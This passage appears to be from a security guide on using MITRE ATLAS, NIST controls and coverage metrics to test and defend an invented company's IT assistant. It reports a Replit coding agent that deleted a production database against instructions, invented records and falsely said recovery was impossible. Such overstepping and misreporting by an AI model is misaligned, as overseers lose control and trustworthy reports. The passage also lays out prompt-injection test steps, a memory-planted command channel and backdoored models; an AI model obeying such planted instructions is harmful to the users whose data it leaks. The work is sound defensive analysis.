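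Detection rules from security companies are another possible shortcut. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, publishes its rules, and a mirror of its rule repository contains version 5.1.0 of the data file for MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS). That version appears to date from November 2025. It has all 16 tactics, but not techniques that MITRE added later, such as using an AI assistant's web page to relay commands to malware (AML.T0114), from June 2026.

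The file in the repository gives rule writers a fixed list of ATLAS identifiers to refer to. It doesn't detect anything itself, so its presence doesn't show how many of Elastic's rules cover attacks on AI. A team that installs the rules should search them for ATLAS identifiers and read the logic of each match, because a rule with an AI label may look only for agent software that starts a command shell, as in the Security Arsenal example.

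### Testing an attack path

Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's first playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios are prompt injections against an organisation's chatbot. The playbooks are written for Ansible, a program that carries out their instructions on other computers. Testers can choose which model to use, so a company should be able to run the same test before and after it replaces a model.

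In May 2026, MITRE still planned to release the code publicly and to write plugins for Caldera, its tool for automating attack emulation. The plugins would be useful for attacks that cross between AI and conventional systems, because a team could run both parts as one exercise. Rubin Lake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess*, a third-party summary, mentions two earlier Caldera plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, which added ATLAS techniques and attacker profiles.

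A team doesn't have to wait for the plugins. MITRE's mitigation for AI red teaming (AML.M0035) recommends placing controlled malicious instructions in content that the system retrieves. For path A, the test could run as follows:

1. Define success and a stopping condition. Success might mean that a particular text reaches a test mailbox outside the company.
2. Put a fake contract with a unique phrase into the retrieval store, so that no real data leaves.
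3. Email the help desk a ticket with the planted instruction, and let staff and the nightly job handle it as usual.
4. Ask the assistant relevant questions and record how far the attack gets each time.
5. Remove the ticket, its copy in the store and anything else the test left behind.

The last step, cleanup, is easy to neglect. MITRE includes persistent instructions among the things to remove, and a forgotten test ticket could cause real contracts to keep going to the test mailbox.

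#### Why one run is not enough

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the result of a test is a rate (the number of successful attacks divided by the number of runs). If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent runs, its highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 1 run | 95% |
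| 0 successes in 20 runs | 14% |
| 0 successes in 59 runs | 5% |
| 0 successes in 300 runs | 1% |

If an attack succeeds in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95 times out of 100. The team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Checking whether a fix has helped takes even more runs. Suppose the attack works 6 times in 100 before the developers rewrite the system prompt and 2 times in 100 afterwards. Chance could explain even a drop this large, because the 95% ranges overlap so much, at roughly 3% to 13% before the rewrite and 0.5% to 7% after it.

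Repeating the same text measures only how well that text works, so the runs should vary. Twenty questions, five wordings of the planted instruction and three repeats of each combination make 300 runs. In one ATLAS case study, Zenity built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and tricked it into emailing out customer data. Zenity's published prompts stopped working after Microsoft fixed the problem, so a test that used only those prompts would now pass, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still be effective.

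The team should also count each stage separately. Invented results for the 300 runs might look like this:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| An employee account asks a question | 300 | |
| The search returns the ticket | 120 | 40% |
| The model follows the instruction | 12 | 10% |
| The email leaves the company | 9 | 75% |
| An analytic raises an alert | 6 | 67% |

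The attack succeeds in 9 of 300 runs, or 3%. If that rate falls to 1% the next month, the model may have become more resistant, or newer documents may have pushed the ticket down the search results. The team can tell which happened only from the figures for each stage. The last row also shows that the team's detection missed three of the nine thefts.

Teams will find little guidance on non-determinism in the usual security frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale, and non-determinism had the lowest average of the nine risk categories, at 1.231. The scores are a rough guide, since the threat list came partly from generative AI and the scoring required judgement.

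MITRE recommends turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which developers repeat after every change, or into conditions for deployment. Such a test normally passes or fails, but for a model it needs a threshold. For example, the company might decide not to deploy a new version if the attack succeeds in more than 3 of 300 runs. The team should store the model version, system prompt and test texts with each result, or later results won't be comparable.

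### From ATLAS mitigations to controls

The July 2026 ATLAS file lists 37 mitigations. MITRE classifies 17 as technical measures specific to AI, 12 as conventional security measures and 7 as policy. The remaining one, AI red teaming, is in all three classes. Only four of the 37 link to a mitigation in ATT&CK: restricting which software libraries a program can load, encryption, code signing and user training. The entries on agents' permissions have no link, although ATT&CK has long recommended limits on privileged accounts, so a team will have to match most of the list to its existing controls by hand.

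The number of mitigations varies a good deal between techniques. Indirect prompt injection has three: logging, red teaming, and validation of the inputs and outputs of an agent's components. Only validation could stop an attack in progress. Three more, covering filters, instructions to the model and training, are linked only to the parent technique, so a team that looks up only the sub-technique will miss them. Data theft through an agent's tools has eight mitigations, and most of them limit what the agent can do, which fits David C's advice to plan for the harm an injection could cause.

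ATLAS mitigations are general advice, but auditors and managers usually work with a formal list of controls. The best-known American list is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which US federal agencies use. For each AI threat, Kressel and colleagues name a related ATLAS technique, list relevant NIST controls and describe the risk that remains. They divide the controls among a system's environment, AI platform, AI models and AI data. They also provide interview questions and expected answers for the people who assess the controls.

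#### One threat followed through

For indirect prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues list six controls, all under the AI platform. The table applies them to the planted ticket.

| NIST control | Usual meaning | Meaning for the assistant | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Accounts get only the permissions they need | The search returns only documents the employee may read | Wider scope |
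| Audit record review (AU-6) | Staff review logs for suspicious activity | The review includes prompts, passages and tool calls | Wider scope, once the records exist |
| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Only certain people can change software and settings | The rule also covers the system prompt and tool definitions | Wider scope |
| System monitoring (SI-4) | Tools watch for attacks | They also watch where the assistant sends data | Wider scope, with new analytics |
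| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Scanners look for malware | A filter looks for instructions in retrieved text | New in practice |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Software checks that input has the right form | Software outside the model checks what goes into and out of its tools | New in practice |

All six belong to NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, so an organisation that follows that baseline already has them on paper. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect and mark 85 as part of at least one NIST baseline. This overlap supports the allied agencies' argument for handling AI within existing security programmes.

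However, a control with a familiar name may not stop the attack. A malware scanner would let the planted ticket through because the ticket contains no code, and conventional input validation would accept it because tickets are supposed to contain English sentences. An auditor could tick off both controls even though the attack would still work. Kressel and colleagues concede that such controls have limited effect, since an injection can come from any uncontrolled source and need not look malicious.

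Their list for this threat also has gaps. It includes log review but not the control for creating logs (AU-2), which appears only under other threats. It has no controls under AI data, perhaps because they define that term as data for training and tuning, which leaves no obvious place for the retrieval store. To cover the rest of path A, a team has to combine the lists for several threats. "Excessive agency" adds least functionality (CM-7), which would justify removing tools the assistant doesn't need. "Sensitive information disclosure" adds information flow enforcement (AC-4), which would justify a list of permitted email recipients.

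Another control for the same threat is *tainting* (SI-20), which means planting data that reveals a leak. The fake contract from the test could stay in the store for this purpose, with an alert if its unique phrase appears in outgoing mail.

SAFE-AI is also becoming dated. Kressel and colleagues worked with an early 2025 version of ATLAS that had 14 tactics and lacked most of the techniques for agents, so AML.T0086 isn't in their tables. They wrote the report because NIST had not yet adapted its controls to AI, but NIST has since started a project to do so, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS). An overlay is a selection of controls adjusted for one kind of system. A team that reports against NIST's list should prefer the official overlays where they fit.

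#### Where to start

The quickest changes for the invented company are all conventional security measures. It can require a second login factor for the old administrator account, patch the room-booking page, reduce that page's container privileges and restrict the email tool to approved addresses. Limiting the search to each employee's own documents takes longer, because the assistant has to pass the employee's identity to the retrieval store, but it reduces the damage in all three paths.

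The new work begins with labelling each passage by its source. The company can then apply a mitigation that MITRE introduced in October 2025 (AML.M0030), which restricts an agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the model's input. For example, if a passage comes from a stranger's ticket, the assistant could still answer the question but would need the employee's confirmation before sending an email.

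Published advice differs on how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Kressel and colleagues recommend human approval for all of an agent's actions. MITRE's later advice in ATLAS is to match the amount of approval to the consequences, with little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks. The later advice seems more realistic because, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes, reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them without looking. The paper also describes how a friendly label such as "Update customer record" can hide what a tool will do. The assistant should therefore ask rarely, and when it does, it should show the recipient and the full text of the email.

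Kressel and colleagues call most controls on AI services, such as a purchased assistant, *hybrid* because the customer and the provider each carry out a part, and they advise writing down who does which. For log review, the provider has to produce the records and the customer has to read them. If the contract doesn't include the records, the customer can't review them.

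## Which AI risks does the tactic structure describe badly or leave out?

A team can write detections and tests only for attacks it knows about, and it learns about most of those from a catalogue such as ATLAS. Critics have published several lists of what ATLAS lacks. MITRE can easily add many of the missing items under existing tactics. But a few risks don't fit a table of attackers' goals, so adding entries won't cover them.

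### Attacks missing from ATLAS in 2025

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides known attacks on AI into eleven types, some with subtypes, and checks whether ATLAS includes each one. Five attacks had no match in the version it used. MITRE's July 2026 file covers more of the attacks than that version did.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Nearest match in the July 2026 file |
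|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Deduces an unknown fact about a person in the training data, such as an illness | Partial: Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) mentions reconstructing sensitive features |
| Property inference | Deduces something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with an illness | Good: Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) includes "global characteristics" of the data |
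| Prompt stealing | Works out from a model's output which prompt produced it | Weak: Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) concerns an application's standing instructions |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further to make it harmful or remove its restrictions | Good: Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) includes fine-tuning, and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) includes changes to a model's parameters |
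| Rowhammer | Reads one area of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring area flip | Partial: Poison AI Model includes direct changes to parameters but doesn't mention hardware |

All five would fit under tactics that ATLAS already has, but some of the matches are easy to overlook. For example, MITRE covers property inference in a few words of an entry with a different name, so an analyst who reads only the titles will probably conclude that it is still missing.

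The two inference attacks don't yet matter to the example company with the IT assistant, because it didn't train its model on its own data. They belong on its list of dropped techniques until someone fine-tunes the model on company data. Rowhammer usually requires the attacker to run a program on the same physical machine as the model, so the cluster's owners are the right people to assess it.

An ATLAS entry can also be too broad. For *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis collected more than 440,000 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and sorted prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. The classes include text that imitates a more trusted source, text that evades inspection and text that gives the model a reason to comply. ATLAS divides prompt injection by how the text arrives or what triggers it, so all six classes can fall under the same sub-technique.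 They also found that common benchmarks for agents leave out parts of this range, and that entrants in a competition to attack an email assistant favoured the kinds of text that benchmarks under-represent. A team that tries five wordings of a planted instruction should therefore take them from different classes.

### The multi-agent comparison and Cisco's criticism

Other critics have scored ATLAS against competing frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* has the largest comparison, scoring 16 frameworks on 193 threats. To identify the threats, its three authors first wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. They then had a generative AI model search each part for threats and explain why each threat differed from those already known for single models. One certified specialist in AI agents reviewed the resulting list of about 1,700 candidates, which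 the authors condensed into the final 193.

The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3%. ATLAS scored lower and didn't lead in any of the three separately ranked phases (design, development and operation). No framework covered most of any risk category, which seems inconsistent with a top score of 65.3%, but the percentage is probably an average score divided by the maximum of three. If the lowest possible score is one, a framework that covers nothing would get 33%, and 65.3% would be slightly less than halfway between no coverage and full coverage.

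The method also put ATLAS at a disadvantage because the authors asked for threats specific to multi-agent systems, which excludes much of what MITRE catalogues. In one of these threats, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday evening, knowing that the system will approve it automatically if nobody reviews it within two hours. ATLAS could add this as an ordinary technique. It already has an entry, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), that covers flooding people with agent actions to review, but MITRE describes the aim as wasting their time and doesn't mention getting a bad request approved.

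*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares existing frameworks with Cisco's own on seven points. It gives ATLAS a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for the AI life cycle and the supply chain, and a "no" for harmful content, agents and tools, handling several kinds of input such as images and sound, and unified integration. Only Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. Cisco sells AI security products, so the ratings need checking against the ATLAS catalogue.

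Cisco's December 2025 report was wrong to give ATLAS a "no" for agents and tools. MITRE's entry for AI Agent Tool Invocation dates from October 2023, and MITRE had already added a group of techniques for agents in autumn 2025. ATLAS did have less on agents that communicate with one another, so "partial" would have been fair. The "no" for several kinds of input is also harsh, since many early ATLAS techniques concerned image classifiers. The criticism about harmful content is stronger.

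Cisco's framework is also organized by attackers' goals, with 40 techniques grouped under 19 objectives. Chang and colleagues list each technique under one objective, though they acknowledge that a technique often serves several. Their alternative therefore has some of the same limits as the structure it is meant to improve on.

MITRE added Command and Control to ATLAS in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The criticism that ATLAS excludes these tactics was still circulating in March 2026, but it is out of date.

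### Several goals in one model call

ATT&CK separates Collection from Exfiltration, which assumes that a defender can detect each one separately. In EchoLeak, Copilot did both in a single answer. In the AWS case, by contrast, the intruders waited almost a month between listing the storage buckets and deleting them, so a defender who noticed the listing had time to prevent the deletion. When a model serves several of an attacker's goals in one call, the defender has no such interval, and the order in which an analyst lists the tactics is arbitrary.

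Even the choice of tactic is uncertain. MITRE treats a jailbreak as Defense Evasion if the attacker wants forbidden information and as Privilege Escalation if they want to use an agent's tools, but a single prompt can aim at both.

MITRE never meant the tactics as a timeline, but that doesn't help a team decide where to intervene. A stronger defense of the framework is that an agent usually needs several calls to do serious harm. The IT assistant has to request a search, receive the result and then request an email. Ordinary software handles each request and can refuse it. The two requests may be only seconds apart, so an alert that an analyst reads the next morning comes too late, but an automatic check can still stop the email before it is sent.

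For a component that can do damage in one call, asking which capabilities it combines is more useful. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes researcher Simon Willison's test for the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use one injected prompt to steal data through an agent that has all three. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two without human approval. The invented assistant has all three. Willison's test doesn't depend on a sequence of steps, but it covers only data theft. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can delete records would pass if it couldn't send anything out.

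### The promptware kill chain

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to restore a sequence. The paper uses "promptware" for text, images or sound that an attacker designs to make a model behave like malware, and it divides such an attack into seven stages. It applies these stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows the number of cases in which the paper records each stage.

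| Stage | What happens | Nearest ATLAS tactic | Cases, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial Access | The attacker's text gets into the model's input | Initial Access, Execution | 36 |
| 2. Privilege Escalation | The text overcomes the model's restrictions | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | 33 |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The text makes the model examine its surroundings | Discovery | 1 |
| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive for later use | Persistence | 17 |
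| 5. Command and Control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | Command and Control | 2 |
| 6. Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Lateral Movement | 11 |
| 7. Actions on Objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | 36 |

Three of the stages appear in nearly every case, so they do little to distinguish one attack from another. Two others are so rare that the only evidence for them is a handful of demonstrations. ATLAS has a tactic for each of the remaining two, Persistence and Lateral Movement.

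Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks have come to involve more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 (58%) and 15 of the 21 since then (71%). No case had more than five. With so few cases, the rise after 2024 could easily be chance. Most of the cases are also researchers' demonstrations, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers found interesting to show.

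The counts also depend on some generous labelling. EchoLeak's entry under Privilege Escalation, "Auto RAG mix", describes how the email reached the model, not how it overcame a restriction. Without that entry, EchoLeak would have three stages instead of four.

The order of the stages is the weakest part of the tactic structure. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. The planted support ticket shows that stages can also occur out of order. It can sit in the retrieval store for weeks before it first enters the model's input, so the fourth stage takes place before the first is complete. This is common, because 9 of the 17 persistent attacks depend on the application retrieving a stored text.

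The stages depend on each other in one respect. An attacker can keep sending a model new commands only if some instruction persists and the application fetches untrusted content from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, researchers planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it check GitHub repeatedly for new commands. Removing either the memory or the web access would have broken that channel. A team can record this dependency as a precondition in its technique table without adopting the kill chain.

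Timing can still matter between model calls. Some designs fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, so a planted instruction can't add new steps. Attackers have bypassed this with an instruction that takes effect later, such as when the user says thanks. ATLAS's sub-technique for triggered prompt injection covers this case.

The kill chain is most useful as a reminder to defend more than the entry point. Brodt and colleagues list measures for each stage, such as asking the user before an agent writes to its memory, or comparing incoming and outgoing text to catch a prompt that copies itself. The kill chain is also easier to explain to a manager than ATLAS's 16 tactics. A team that already uses ATLAS gains little else from it, and has to remember that two familiar names have different meanings. In the kill chain, Reconnaissance comes after the break-in, and Privilege Escalation,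 which concerns permissions in ATLAS, concerns what a model will do. The IT assistant may send an email for an attacker without any such escalation, since sending email is part of its job.

### Harm without an attacker

MITRE begins the definition of every ATLAS tactic with the words "The adversary is", so no tactic covers an agent that causes damage by itself. In 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the database. Help Net Security takes this example from a 2026 OWASP report, which found that no attacker was involved.

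ATLAS has a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, and the deleted database looks just like the result of that technique. But an analyst who recorded the deletion under it would have to invent an attacker and a motive, and the record would distort any count of attacks.

OWASP argues that the cause matters less than it seems. The assistant could delete the database because it had permission to, and an attacker could have used the same permission through a prompt injection. Limiting that permission reduces the risk in both cases. This is a good argument for permissions, backups and confirmation prompts, but it doesn't apply to every control. For example, a filter that looks for hostile instructions can't stop a deletion that happens without any.

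Suppose the IT assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names and emails one of them the other's contract. A list of approved addresses wouldn't help if both suppliers are on it. The alert for an address that appears in a retrieved passage but not in the employee's question would probably help, because it compares actions and doesn't depend on motive. The team can therefore include such accidents in its technique table as rows with no tactic and "error" as the cause. When it investigates them, it should also rely on the tool log rather than the assistant's account, since the Replit assistant's account of the damage was false.

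### Attacks during training

ATLAS has entries for poisoned training data and altered models, but these attacks may take place long before the victim chooses a model, either inside another company or on public web pages that a developer later collects. The victim has no logs from that time, and the developer may not have kept any.

ATT&CK has a similar limitation, since attackers also register domains and write malware where the victim can't see them. But those steps are only preparation, and the intrusion that follows leaves traces on the victim's systems. A poisoned model is already compromised when the company downloads it. After that, the only visible event is the model producing output, which is routine. MITRE notes that an altered model may behave normally except for selected inputs or circumstances, so it can also pass the tests a company runs before deployment.

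The entry is still useful because it helps the team decide what to ask the publisher. But the team shouldn't treat it like a technique for which it hasn't yet written a detection, because more logging at the company won't recover what happened during training. The company can control how much a bad model could do, and the limits on the assistant's search and email tools work whether the harmful instruction came from a ticket or from the model's parameters.

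### Harmful content

A chatbot can also do harm by answering a question. If an employee asks the IT assistant how to deal with a swollen laptop battery and gets dangerous advice, nobody has broken in and no control has failed in the usual sense. An attack path for this event would have no attacker steps leading up to the harmful answer.

ATLAS covers some harmful content, so Cisco's flat "no" is not quite accurate. The Societal Harm entry, from October 2023, gives the example of exposing children to vulgar material, and LLM Jailbreak covers users who get around a model's restrictions. But MITRE defines these harms as what results when an adversary abuses a system, so ATLAS leaves out bad advice given in reply to an innocent question. It also doesn't sort harmful content by type, whereas Chang and colleagues list 25 categories.

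It is reasonable to argue that a security catalogue should leave content review to another team. Chang and colleagues object that attackers combine content and security problems, for example by using one prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract training data. Their example shows that the two teams need to share logs and test results, but not that they need a single matrix. A content category describes what is wrong with an answer, while a technique describes how somebody caused it.

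*SoK* distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is useful for dividing the assessment work. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, but a test for harmful content would miss it because the output is harmless. Getting a forbidden answer from a model without a system prompt is a jailbreak, which a test of the application's rules would miss because there are no application instructions to override.

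### Using NIST's and OWASP's lists beside the matrix

Two other catalogues help with these limits because they sort risks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft of NIST Special Publication 2400-102, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new edition, which follows one from 2025, concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", which affects searches of the document.

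The life-cycle stage is the most useful addition for training-time attacks, because it leads directly to the question of who controlled the system at that stage. The drawback is that the same attack can appear more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition listed model poisoning under three identifiers, and that two of its entries described identical attacks under different goals. The draft still uses goals as one of its levels, so some of this repetition may remain. Kiribuchi and colleagues also found no entry in the 2025 edition for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning.

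OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists weaknesses, as its older list for APIs does. OWASP (2025) links entries to known cases, such as EchoLeak for Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and the attack on Amazon's coding assistant for Tool Misuse (ASI02). Some entries describe risks that can start without an attacker. Cascading Failures (ASI08), as the identity company Auth0 summarises it, begins with a single fault that spreads and grows across a network of agents. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), in which an agent persuades people to do something unsafe, describes the Copilot payment demonstration well. Rogue Agents (ASI10) fits the Replit case poorly, despite its name, because Auth0's summary refers to compromised agents.

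A team can add both lists as columns to the table it already has, with one row for each thing that could happen:

| What could happen | ATLAS | OWASP's agentic list | Life-cycle stage, and who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows an instruction in a planted ticket | AML.T0051.001 | ASI01 | Operation: the company |
| The assistant emails a contract to the wrong supplier by mistake | None | ASI02 is the closest | Operation: the company |
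| The downloaded model contains a backdoor | AML.T0018.000 | ASI04, on the supply chain | Training: the publisher |
| The assistant gives an employee dangerous advice | None | None | Training: the publisher; operation: the company |

The ATLAS column points to techniques and recorded cases, and the OWASP column identifies the flaw a developer should fix. The last column names who has to act or supply evidence. The fourth row still needs a content list because neither ATLAS nor OWASP has a category for it.

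Any total should exclude the extra labels, as it should cross-references between ATLAS and ATT&CK. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten agentic categories, according to Help Net Security. NIST is accepting comments on its draft until 18 December 2026, and the identifiers may change before the final version.

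## What does a coverage figure say about security?

Sooner or later, somebody asks a security team how much of the matrix it covers. The usual answer is a percentage:

coverage = in-scope techniques with at least one detection or control ÷ all in-scope techniques

Both parts of the coverage fraction depend on choices. The team decides which techniques are in scope and what counts as covering one, while MITRE decides how finely to divide attacks into techniques. Changing any of these choices can change the percentage without changing an attacker's chances of success.

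### 75% coverage with the worst path open

Suppose the company with the IT assistant has 20 techniques in scope, 13 from its three attack paths and seven others. It has a detection or control for 15, so its coverage is 75%. The five uncovered techniques are the planted ticket, the poisoned retrieval store, the indirect injection, the document search and the outgoing email. These make up all of path A, which the company ranked as its most serious.

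Gaps tend to cluster, because one missing log can hide several techniques. Four of the five techniques in path A can be recognised only from the AI component's own records, so a company that doesn't keep those records misses all four. The five gaps are therefore probably more likely to match path A exactly than if they were scattered at random among the 20 techniques, when the chance would be 1 in 15,504. A missing log also hid both Collection and Exfiltration from the AWS victim, which had left file-access logging off.

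An alternative is to count paths:

path measure = known attack paths that at least one tested control stops ⁠÷ all known attack paths

Suppose the company has reduced the room-booking container's privileges and confirmed that testers can no longer break out of it. The company also has an alert for unapproved changes to the system prompt, but nobody has tested the alert.

| | Path A: planted ticket | Path B: room-booking page | Path C: administrator account |
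|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Tested control that stops the path | None | Reduced container privileges | None |

The path measure is 1 of 3, or 33%. An alert counts only if a person or program can act on it before the harm is done, so path C might stay open even if the alert works.

The company could also raise coverage without raising the path measure. A detection for known injection phrases would raise coverage to 80%, but anyone who reworded the instruction could still use path A. The company could instead stop the nightly job from copying outsiders' tickets into the retrieval store and test that a planted ticket no longer gets in. That would also raise coverage to 80%, and it would double the path measure to 2 of 3.

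The path measure also has weaknesses. It leaves out any path the team didn't think of, and a team can improve its result by listing several easy variants of a path it has already stopped. It also treats all paths as equally harmful. A step that depends on a model's behaviour counts as stopped if the attack's success rate in repeated tests stays below a limit set by the team. The measure is most useful when the team lists the paths by name beside it.

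### How the catalogue changes the percentage

A new release of ATT&CK or ATLAS can immediately change a company's coverage figure. The table starts with the company covering 15 of 20 techniques and assumes that its defences stay the same. When a technique gains sub-techniques, both the technique and its sub-techniques are counted, as in ATLAS.

| Change to the list | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 (75%) |
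| MITRE adds five techniques that the team can't detect | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| A covered technique gains three sub-techniques, and the old detection works for all of them | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| A covered technique gains three sub-techniques, and the old detection works for one | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| An uncovered technique gains three sub-techniques | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| The team rules two uncovered techniques out of scope | 15 of 18 (83%) |

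A team's coverage percentage can fall sharply between ATLAS releases because ATLAS grows so fast. A team that covered 84 of its 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 had 75% coverage. The same 84 would be 47% of the 178 in the July 2026 release. ATT&CK grows more slowly, so its releases change coverage percentages much less, apart from the split of Defense Evasion.

Scope matters just as much when comparing published averages. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that the security company Conifers found organisations covered 64% of the ATT&CK techniques relevant to them. An earlier industry figure, in Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, is 21%, but this is a share of all ATT&CK techniques. It also covers only SIEMs, the systems that collect an organisation's logs and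 run detection rules on them, while Conifers included other security tools. The two figures therefore don't show that coverage tripled.

Companies can already buy coverage scores for AI. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) describes a service that produces a scorecard for ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. In one customer trial, the service identified detections that would raise ATT&CK coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 techniques. UltraViolet says the service checks whether detections can fire on the customer's data, which is better than counting rules, but the company doesn't say in the announcement whether the extra detections would have stopped any particular attack path.

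### Deployed, working and useful detections

A team may count a technique as covered because a rule labelled with it is switched on. Conifers examined 14,652 detections among its customers and found that, in the average organisation, 47% of detections needed attention, though dashboards still showed them as deployed. Some had faulty logic, some searched the wrong data, and others depended on logs that had stopped arriving. The 47% also includes duplicate and noisy rules, which may still fire, so it isn't the share of broken detections. The earlier SIEM research found that 13% of rules could never fire. Both figures come from companies with an interest in finding such problems.

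If two of the example company's 15 covered techniques depended on broken rules, its dashboard would still show 75% coverage, but its real coverage would be 65%.

A working rule may also catch only one form of a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting *implementations*, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, with another command-line program or by editing the Registry directly, and each method leaves different evidence. If a technique has eight known implementations and the team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2 of 8, even though a heatmap might show the whole technique in green.

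Feffer also scores each detection on *robustness*, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and *precision*, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that matches one malicious file name is precise, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file. A rule that fires whenever the assistant sends an email would be hard to evade but nearly useless, because it would also flag normal email.

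MITRE has automated these measurements for ATT&CK, with detailed log mappings for Windows. A team assessing an AI assistant would have to list the implementations itself. For the planted prompt, they might include text in a ticket, text in a shared file and text in a scanned image. A filter that reads only tickets would cover one of these three.

Full coverage may not be desirable. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules of three commercial products that look for attacks on computers: Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They compared 2,251 labelled rules, collected in October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Each product covered between 48% and 55% of them. When they counted only the rules that the vendor rated as high risk, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic. Carbon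 Black had no comparable risk score.

All three products left the same 53 techniques uncovered. For 21 of these, the known detection methods were ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Others happen outside the monitored computers or depend on the customer's own applications. These include Steal Application Access Token, one of the main conventional techniques against an agent. Virkud and colleagues conclude that a vendor who tried to cover every technique might have to accept worse detection rules.

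### Whether people and products agree on labels

Coverage figures from different teams or products are comparable only if they apply the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues tested this by comparing the labels that different products gave to the same threat, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw. They found 37 threats that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and only one threat had identical labels. Overall, products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

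Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because one criminal group may use many techniques and two products may detect different parts of its activity. Rules that look for nearly the same event provide better evidence. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled it as a Command and Control technique and Splunk as an Exfiltration technique. An analyst using Elastic would think the attacker was controlling the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would think data was being stolen. Both labels are reasonable, but the same rule would fill a different cell on each company's map.

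When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE staff the results, one staff member argued that varied labels might even be good. That is plausible when an experienced analyst uses the labels to explain an alert, but varied labels are a poor basis for a coverage percentage.

People agree more when they label the same text under shared instructions. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences from threat reports and reached an average kappa of 0.68 after reviewing the sentences they had agreed on least. For 49 of the 114 techniques, kappa was 0.7 or lower, which did not exceed the study's quality threshold. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76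 on its main dataset. Annotators sometimes disagreed when a sentence made the tactic clear but not the technique, because one guessed the technique and the other left it blank.

Automatic labelling doesn't remove the problem. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes attack paths for an application and assigns a technique to each step. Language-model judges rated 29% of the labels defensible when the system chose them by text similarity, and 63% when a language model chose them in a single call. A team that builds its coverage map this way should check the labels before calculating anything from them.

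#### Agreement on ATLAS labels

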